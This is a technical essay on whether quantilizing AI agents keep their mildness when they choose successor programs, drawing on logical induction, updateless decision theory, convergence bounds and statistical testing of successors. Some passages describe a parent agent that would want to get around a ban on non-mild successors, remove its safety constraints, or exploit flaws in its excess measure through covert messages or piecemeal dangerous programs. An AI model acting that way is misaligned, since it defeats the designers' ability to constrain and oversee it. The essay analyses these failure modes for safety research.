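The agent's memory also limits the result. If the agent remembers only its last few actions and assumes that it chose the earlier ones in its usual way, the proof covers only about as many steps as the agent remembers. This is because a later self that has forgotten the start of a switch to b will reason as if the switch began later.

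### Choosing the next program

In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, each agent chooses an action together with the program that will make the next choice. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action. The post argues that if the first agent is a maximizer of this kind, every successor will be one too.

The proof has four main assumptions:

- If the agent is going to take action 4, its expected utility for "I take an action" equals its expected utility for action 4.
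- The environment is fair, meaning that learning which action the maximizer takes is not bad news about what another program would achieve with the same action.
- The next agent can compute the first move of every rival program and can choose the rival's own successor.
- The parent trusts its later expectations even after it assumes some fact φ: Eₙ("Eₘ(U)" | φ) = Eₙ(U | φ).

The third assumption lets a maximizer copy its rivals' strategies. The post's example is an environment that rewards the hamster dance. An agent that only half remembers the steps has a reason to hand over to a program that contains them. But if the agent can compute the program's next move, it can make that move itself and remain a maximizer. The next maximizer therefore estimates that it will do at least as well as any rival, and the fourth assumption makes this later estimate a reason for the parent to choose the maximizer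 now.

The fourth assumption, conditional future-trust, is the most doubtful. The post itself calls it "emphatically false in general". For example, suppose φ says that some remote digit of π is even, and U is 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Given φ, the parent expects U to be 1, but it expects its later self to estimate U at 0.5, because the later self won't have computed the digit.

In the proof, φ describes what the parent has just done, and the post's defence is that the later self will know φ. A commenter objected that, even in the limit, a logical inductor doesn't become certain of a true sentence that the axioms leave undecided, and suggested moving the condition inside the later expectation. The author replied that the proof needs the condition outside, because the parent assumes φ while predicting what its later self will believe. The author also restricted the claim to sentences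 that will be proved or disproved, and agreed with the commenter that this has to happen by the day of the later choice. In a further reply, the author was less confident that conditional future-trust holds for all conditions, and had not yet worked out where it fails.

The published theorems do cover one case. If a program can determine the truth of φ in time polynomial in m, then the weight 1(φ) is price-generable, and No Expected Net Update under Conditionals gives

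Eₙ("U · 1(φ)") ≈ₙ Eₙ("Eₘ(U) · 1(φ)").

If the probability of φ doesn't shrink towards zero, dividing by it yields conditional future-trust in the limit. However, whether φ is true depends on a sharp comparison between the parent's own prices, and recomputing those prices may take too long if the successor acts the next day. The derivation works if the successor acts late enough that a program can redo the parent's decision first.

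Even then, the post's proof uses exact equalities, and a logical inductor satisfies the corresponding statements only in the limit.

### Agents that decide without updating

Demski and colleagues prove their tiling theorems for *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that updates on the coin would want to bind its later self before the toss. A UDT agent lacks this motive because it will pay anyway.

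One version of UDT chooses a complete policy at once. If utility depends only on a policy's behavior, any self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying itself, so the agent never strictly prefers self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single computation makes every choice, so there is no later agent to trust.

Their main theorem concerns an earlier version, UDT 1.0, which chooses its response to each observation separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. The theorem has to rule out such traps, and it assumes the following:

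- Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it while being disposed to respond that way anyway.
- The agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, considered alone, is also best in combination with the best ordinary action now.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which actions this will produce.
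- The agent expects at least as much from "I will make the best choice there" as from the actual best choice, even if it doesn't know which choice that is.

Under these assumptions, no self-modification is strictly better than the best ordinary action. The agent can force a particular response on its later self, but it expects the later self to do at least as well if left alone.

The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches and its last assumption, *Faith in Joint Argmax*, as rather strong. It compares the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption nearly violates the Vingean Principle, because the agent needn't predict its later action but must predict that action's value as accurately as if it could predict the action itself.

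Logical induction might describe such predictions more realistically, but it doesn't yet fit UDT. An inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for commitments. A UDT agent would also need probabilities for its own possible future states of belief, but a sentence listing all of an inductor's prices on a given day is far longer than any sentence it prices that day.

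*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an anonymous note, weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing a shortfall of ε. If the best later choice is worth 0.9 and the agent expects only 0.85 from "I will make the best choice", then ε is 0.05. Its first theorem is that the agent then prefers a self-modification by at most ε. This follows because the original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and the remaining steps leave the shortfall unchanged.

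The note then argues that learning drives the *average* shortfall to zero, which would still allow large shortfalls that become rarer over time. The argument assumes that a program within the agent's time budget can tell on which days the agent makes each choice, which comes close to assuming that the agent can predict itself. To guarantee the best overall result, the agent must try every relevant pair of actions infinitely often. These later theorems need an independent check before anyone relies on them. They also apply only if the agent and its successor share one inductor, and the note leaves open the case of a successor with its own inductor.

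Demski's own work has moved in a different direction. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper that drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he was still looking for the next tiling theorem.

### A quantilizer in the maximizer's place

All of these arguments except the one about complete policies depend on the later agent taking an action it rates at least as highly as any alternative. A quantilizer doesn't do this. By its own estimates, it does at least as well as any rival whose density ratio is at most 1/q, but a rival with a higher ratio can beat it.

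In the earlier example of four equally likely actions, with q = 1/2 and later estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, a quantilizing successor rates its choice at 0.8 on average. A maximizing successor takes the best action and rates its choice at 0.9. In the limit, the parent expects each choice to be worth what its later self will estimate, so it prefers the maximizer by 0.1.

Stronger self-trust doesn't help, because a parent that trusts its later estimates has reason to want the action they rate highest. The updateless theorem fails because of the same gap. If the parent can force its later self, a quantilizer, to take the action that later self rates highest, the parent expects 0.9 from doing so and 0.8 from leaving the quantilizer alone.

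A weaker tiling result still holds, and it follows from the theorems about the later self. It needs a continuous rule that is nearly as good as an exact quantilizer. One such rule raises each action's density ratio linearly from 0 to 1/q as the action's estimate crosses a band of width δ, with the band placed so that the probabilities add up to 1. This rule and an exact quantilizer assign the same probability to each action outside the band and the same total probability to the actions inside it, so the rule loses at most δ by the later self's estimates.

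On day m, the later self rates its own choice at most δ below that of any rival with price-generable action probabilities and a density ratio of at most 1/q. The theorem No Expected Net Update under Conditionals applies to both agents' action probabilities, so in the limit the parent expects the rival's true utility to exceed its later self's by at most δ. Unlike the theorem about fixed sequences of actions, this result covers rivals that consult the later prices. But it covers only one choice, and it assumes that utility depends only on the action, not on which program takes it.

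Because the agent acts randomly, the value of "whatever I do" in the theorem about carrying on as oneself has to become an average over the actions the agent might draw. This change is harmless, but the theorem's inequality fails. Suppose actions 0 and 1 are equally likely under γ, the better one is worth 1 and the other 0, and q = 0.8. The quantilizer takes the better action with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it scores 0.625 on average. A simple program that always takes the better action scores 1, so the parent would rather switch to it.

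Strategy stealing becomes harder too. A maximizer can copy any move it can compute, but a quantilizer can raise a move's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability. If q = 0.01 and γ makes the right dance step with probability 0.001, the quantilizer makes it at most 10% of the time, so it still has a reason to hand over to the program that can perform the dance.

*Probabilistic Tiling* describes a related tension for maximizers. Its proof fails if the agent sometimes explores, meaning it takes a random action to see what happens. But without exploration, the agent may have to condition on actions it gives almost no probability, and the results can be nonsensical. A maximizer can limit the loss by exploring rarely. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, exploring with probability 0.001 lowers its expected utility by at most 0.001 per choice. The quantilizer's disadvantage of 0.1 doesn't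 shrink in this way, because the quantilizer needs its randomness to be mild.

A quantilizer can at least explore without exceeding its density limit. If it sometimes draws directly from γ, those draws have a density ratio of 1, so the overall ratio is still at most 1/q. It can therefore try every action that has nonzero probability under γ.

### Making mildness a condition

Self-trust leads the parent to rank the maximizer first, so the parent has to restrict which successors it will consider. The obvious rule is to admit only candidates it thinks are at least 99% likely to be mild, then choose the one with the highest expected utility.

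This rule can perversely favor candidates that are more likely to be maximizers. Suppose one candidate is certainly a quantilizer worth 0.8, while another has a 1% chance of being a maximizer worth 0.9 and is otherwise the same quantilizer. The second candidate's expected utility is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.801. Both candidates pass the test, so the parent picks the second. With many candidates, the parent will tend to pick those that only just pass.

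The parent can avoid this by ranking successors by expected utility minus expected excess, where the excess is the total amount by which a successor's action probabilities go over their limits. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. If a successor has excess e, shifting that much probability from actions over their limits to actions under theirs makes it mild and lowers its expected utility by at most e. So no successor can score higher than the best mild one. In the example, the maximizer has an excess of 0.5 and scores 0.4. The suspicious candidate has an expected excess of 0.005 and scores 0.796, so the parent prefers the certain quantilizer.

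If a parent checks only its immediate successor, that successor may still build a maximizer. Demski and colleagues point out that a desirable property rarely tiles alone, because every property that a tiling argument uses must also persist. The charge must therefore cover all later agents' choices. If there are finitely many choices, and each has its own utility between 0 and 1 that depends only on the action taken at that choice, no later agent can raise its score by going over the limit. The parent then gains nothing from a successor that drops the charge.

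But a parent that ranks successors in this way is *maximizing* expected utility minus expected excess, so it will tend to exploit any flaw in how it measures the excess. It might favour a successor whose ranking code sends messages, or one that spells out a dangerous program through many small choices, since neither would necessarily increase the measured excess. The parent could instead quantilize over the admitted successors, but it would then need a base distribution over programs and a reason to trust that distribution.

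An outright ban on non-mild successors avoids the calculation, but the parent would still expect more utility from a maximizer and so would have a motive to get around the ban. *Seeking Collaborators* warns against this situation, in which designers are in effect fighting an AI system that would remove its safety constraints given the chance.

The parent would have no such motive if it cared about the costs that the stated utility omits. Suppose it knows only that these hidden costs average η under γ, and it judges each successor by the worst way they could be distributed over the actions. A successor with a maximum density ratio of r can then incur a hidden cost of up to rη. The maximizer scores 0.9 − 4η and the quantilizer 0.8 − 2η, so the parent prefers the quantilizer if η is above 0.05. For η between 0.05 and 0.2, no other way of choosing among the four actions scores higher.

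This may be why *Seeking Collaborators* suggests that infra-Bayesianism could help quantilizer-like strategies to tile. Infra-Bayesianism scores a plan by its worst expected result over a set of probability distributions. The project description lists the idea as a research topic but gives no theorem.

Worst-case scoring doesn't make ordinary quantilizers tile over several choices. In the earlier two-round game with q = 0.125, quantilizing each round separately scores about 0.21 more than quantilizing both jointly, but its density ratio can reach 64 instead of 8. If η is now the average hidden cost of a pair of choices, the parent prefers the joint rule once η is above about 0.004. After a first number of 1, the joint rule picks the second number uniformly between 0.5 and 1, while a successor that treats the second round as a fresh problem always picks a number above 0.875. The parent would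 want to modify that successor, even though its second-round choice stays within the same density limit of 1/q.

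## Checking whether the guarantee holds within a finite number of steps

A parent that has to choose a successor on day 1,000 needs sound beliefs about it on that day, but being a logical inductor doesn't ensure this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove (*Closure under Finite Perturbations*) that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, someone ruins an inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero, and the result is still a logical inductor.

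Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the logical induction criterion. An inductor could be certain for its first million days that every successor is mild, including those that obviously maximize, and still meet the criterion. Every theorem that follows from the criterion, including Self-Trust, would still hold for it. The criterion alone therefore can't limit the parent's error on any particular day.

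The proof uses the definition of exploitation. Suppose a trader exploits the changed market. A second trader can make the same trades in the original market from day 1,000,001 onwards, with the altered early prices written into its code wherever the strategy refers to them. The values of the two traders' holdings differ by at most a fixed amount, which depends on what each gained or lost in the first million days. A fixed amount can't turn an unlimited profit into a limited one, so the second trader exploits the original market. This is impossible because the original market is a logical inductor, so no trader can exploit the changed market.

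The theorem also lets a designer who has checked the first 500 successors by hand write the results into the inductor's prices without losing any of the guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an inductor may sometimes become completely certain of an unwarranted conclusion, but that it always corrects such errors eventually. However, the parent can't tell from the criterion whether today's prices contain such an error.

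### No computable deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues leave open most of the question of how long the parent has to wait. They expect a trade-off between the computing time an inductor spends on each day and the number of days its prices take to settle, but they don't quantify it. Even the running time of their algorithm is undetermined, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

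"Logical Induction" proves one limit that applies to every logical inductor: no program can take any sentence φ and tolerance ε and compute a day after which the price of φ will always stay above 1 − ε if φ is provable.

No program can compute, for every sentence φ and tolerance ε, a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. Such a program could be extended to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. The extended program would run two searches side by side and stop when one succeeds. The first looks for a proof of φ, and the second looks for a tolerance ε and a day after the deadline for that ε on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ isn't provable, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds.

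This rules out a single method for setting deadlines for all sentences. Sampling claims can still have a deadline, since a finite calculation settles each of them and a program can work out how long that calculation takes. But the parent wanted the inductor's estimate because it can't wait for the calculation, so a deadline that falls after 2²⁰⁰ runs of the successor is no use to it.

Later work doesn't seem to have supplied a rate. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Roughly, its agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. An agent can meet that requirement however long it delays the first test. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction using the 2016 criterion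 and contrasts it with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within its search budget, that its opponent will cooperate. A parent that finds a proof of the sampling claim can likewise rely on it that day.

People disagree about how much the lack of a convergence rate matters. In the forum thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant expects logical inductors to have efficient analogues for some large natural class of problems, though nobody knows them yet. Another finds the reliance on limits more worrying here than in the rest of computer science. Slow algorithms often lead to fast ones, but there is no computable bound on how long an inductor's prices take to converge.

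Critics compare two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method usually gets close within a few steps. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order also gets arbitrarily close eventually, but it takes too long to be useful. The critics also imagine an inductor that stops adding new traders after an astronomically large number of them. The theorems would no longer hold for it, but no price that anyone could live to see would change.

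### What the construction does bound

The defenders' best reply is that the published algorithm limits how much a trader can gain, though not when. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state the bound below as a theorem, but it follows from their construction.

The algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders and combines them into one "trading firm". For each whole number b, the firm runs a copy of the kth trader that can't lose more than b dollars, and scales that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). The kth trader makes no trades before day k. Each day n, the algorithm chooses prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the firm gains less than $1 over all days.

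Now single out the kth trader's copy with budget b, and let G be its gain before scaling. The other copies can lose at most their budgets, and after scaling, all the budgets together come to $2. So the firm's gain is at least 2^(−k−b)·G − 2. Since this must be less than 1,

G < 3·2^(k+b).

For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, the ceiling is 3 × 2²¹, or about $6.3 million. If the trader gains one cent from each of the parent's errors once the claim is settled, the bound allows about 630 million errors. At one judgement a day, the parent could be wrong every day for 1.7 million years. The bound also doesn't restrict which days the errors fall on.

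The bound counts only errors that this trader can exploit. The trader needs an efficient rule for spotting them, and it misses any that occur while its dollar is committed to an unsettled claim. But the algorithm may make far fewer errors than the bound allows.

Twentieth place is also an optimistic assumption. If the list orders programs by length, a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, comes at around position 2¹⁰⁰. The firm ignores it until day 2¹⁰⁰, and the program's ceiling is 3·2^(2¹⁰⁰+1) dollars. Weighting traders by program length instead of position would help. A 100-bit program could then have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a ceiling of about 10³¹ dollars. *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* expresses the hope that traders with short descriptions will be more useful, which fits this weighting.

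A designer can get a much stronger guarantee for a few chosen traders, because the construction works with any computable list that includes every trader. Suppose the first trader on the list looks for signs of immoderate successors and bets against them. With a budget of $1, the ceiling on its winnings is 3 × 2² = $12. It can therefore profit from fewer than 12 cases in which the parent gives full confidence to a false claim, or from fewer than 1,200 one-cent errors. This is a finite guarantee, but it covers only the mistakes the designer thought to look for.

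The algorithm is also hard to run because it finds each day's prices by brute force. It tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every assignment of true and false to the sentences the firm trades. With 300 sentences, each list must be checked against about 10⁹⁰ assignments.

### Errors about rare events

Even if the parent knew that its error on the day of the decision was at most 0.02, that would be good enough only for common events, because the errors in the theorems are additive. With a threshold of 0.95, Self-Trust then guarantees only that the cases in which the later self is confident and the sampling claim is true have an expected weight of at least 0.95 times that of all the confident cases, minus 0.02. If the confident cases are rare, dividing by their small expected weight magnifies the 0.02 error.

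If the later self is confident half the time, dividing by 0.5 gives the claim a conditional probability of at least 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91. If it is confident a tenth of the time, this lower bound falls to 0.75. If it is confident only 1% of the time, the guaranteed weight is 0.0095 − 0.02, which is negative, so the guarantee holds even if the claim is false every time the later self is confident in it.

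To get a floor of 0.90 for a condition with probability 0.01, the parent needs an error of at most 0.0005. If the condition has probability 0.0001, the error must be at most 0.000005. The bound on traders' gains is weakest for errors this small, because a trader earns little from each one. At 0.0005 dollars per error, the 20th trader could profit from more than 12 billion errors before reaching its ceiling.

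An error of 0.02 in the parent's estimate of the excess would also be much larger than the earlier bound of 0.0001 on a mild successor's expected cost.

### Small errors in a long line

Errors that shrink to zero can still add up. Suppose the parent underestimates the excess of the nth successor by 1/n. The error vanishes in the limit, as the theorems require, but over a million successors the errors total

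1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.4.

If each successor can separately do between 0 and 1 unit of harm, the total of the parent's errors is added directly to the bound on expected harm. With q = 0.01 and an expected harm of one in ten billion under the base distribution, a million perfectly mild successors would do at most 0.01 units of expected harm in total. The parent's errors raise this bound by 14.4.

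When a single failure would be disastrous, a late start doesn't help much. Suppose the nth successor has a 1/n chance of not being mild at all, independently of the others, and the parent's line begins with the 1,001st. Each successor is then at least 99.9% likely to be mild. The chance that every successor up to the millionth is mild is

(1000/1001) × (1001/1002) × … × (999,999/1,000,000) = 1/1000.

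If the nth successor's chance of failure were 1/n² instead, the chance of any failure from the 1,001st successor onwards would be below one in a thousand, however many successors followed. Both 1/n and 1/n² tend to zero, so a theorem about limits doesn't distinguish them.

The criterion itself is a little stricter. If each result is known before the next judgement, a trader could buy the excess of each successor at the parent's price and gain 1/n on the nth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a logical inductor can't make this error forever. But after a million successors the trader has made only $14.40, far below the 20th trader's ceiling of $6.3 million. Within that million, the ceiling would stop the errors only if the designer had put this trader first on the list, where its ceiling would be $12. The trader would reach that after about 91,000 successors.

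Because this sum grows slowly, it also limits what the parent can learn about events that become rarer. The theorems on bias apply to any weights with an infinite total, so they cover an event that has probability 1/n on day n, but the parent should expect to see that event only about 14 times in a million days. If the probability is 1/n², the expected number of occurrences never reaches 1.65, and the theorems don't apply to weights equal to those probabilities because their total is finite.

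### The receding island

The theorem about an agent carrying on as itself has a related weakness in that it covers only a fixed number of steps. Its proof assumes that the agent is competent after every possible history of its last few actions. With two possible actions and c steps, there are 2^c such requirements, or 1,024 for ten steps. Each requirement holds only in the limit. For a given tolerance, each is met from some day on, and all of them are met after the latest of those days.

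If the number of steps grows with time, there may be no such day. Suppose the agent's plan gets one step longer every day and each new step adds a requirement. If the tth requirement takes 2ᵗ days to hold closely, then on day 1,000 the plan depends on 1,000 requirements, but only the first nine hold closely.

The theorem's write-up compares this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding. A swimmer can be convinced that anyone who kept going would arrive, and still stay on land because at any stroke they might decide, for some unknown reason, to drown. Suppose the swimmer is 99.9% sure of continuing at each stroke and the island is 1,000 strokes away. If the doubts are independent, the chance of arriving is about 37%. If the doubt at each stroke then falls tenfold, to 0.01%, but the distance grows a hundredfold, to 100,000 strokes, the chance drops to less than one in 20,000.

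*Probabilistic Tiling* doesn't need a growing list of requirements, because each agent in its argument judges only the next one. But once the argument's exact equalities become approximate, each handover adds its own error, and over a long line of agents these errors can add up without bound, as errors of 1/n do.

### Testing the successor instead

A simple experiment can give the parent an upper bound on the successor's failure rate by a definite day. If 30,000 independent trials produce no failures, the 3/n rule used earlier for harmless draws from γ puts the failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, because a successor that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has only about a 5% chance of passing the test. One in 10,000 is the largest ε that the parent could accept in the earlier example.

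In the best case, each trial picks a random situation and runs the successor there on every string of random bits, which checks the whole sampling claim for that situation. With 16 random bits, one trial takes 65,536 runs and the whole test takes about two billion, which is feasible for a fast program. With 200 random bits, the parent can only run the successor once in each situation and watch for failures it specified beforehand. The test then gives an upper bound on the rate of those failures, but not on the total excess.

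The calculation assumes that the trials come from the same range of situations the successor will face in use, that the successor behaves the same way in both, and that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 trials are 300 situations repeated 100 times each, and the successor does the same thing each time a situation repeats, they count as only 300 trials and support a failure rate below 1%. An inductor's theorems don't assume independence or that later successors resemble earlier ones, which is partly why they can't give a specific day by which the guarantee holds.

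The parent must also choose the number of trials in advance and count every failure. If one trial fails, the same conclusion requires about 47,000 trials in total. A designer who repairs the program after a failure has a new program and must restart the trials.

Testing many candidates and keeping one that passes weakens the result further. Suppose 20 candidates each fail on average once in 10,000 trials. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The test also rejects some good candidates, since a successor that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has only a 74% chance of passing.

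Testing a long line of successors takes many trials. If one program is to make a million choices with at most about a 10% chance of any failure, its failure rate must be below one in ten million, and showing this takes about 30 million failure-free trials. If every successor is a different program, results for one may not apply to the others. Giving each of a million programs its own 30,000 trials would take 30 billion trials.
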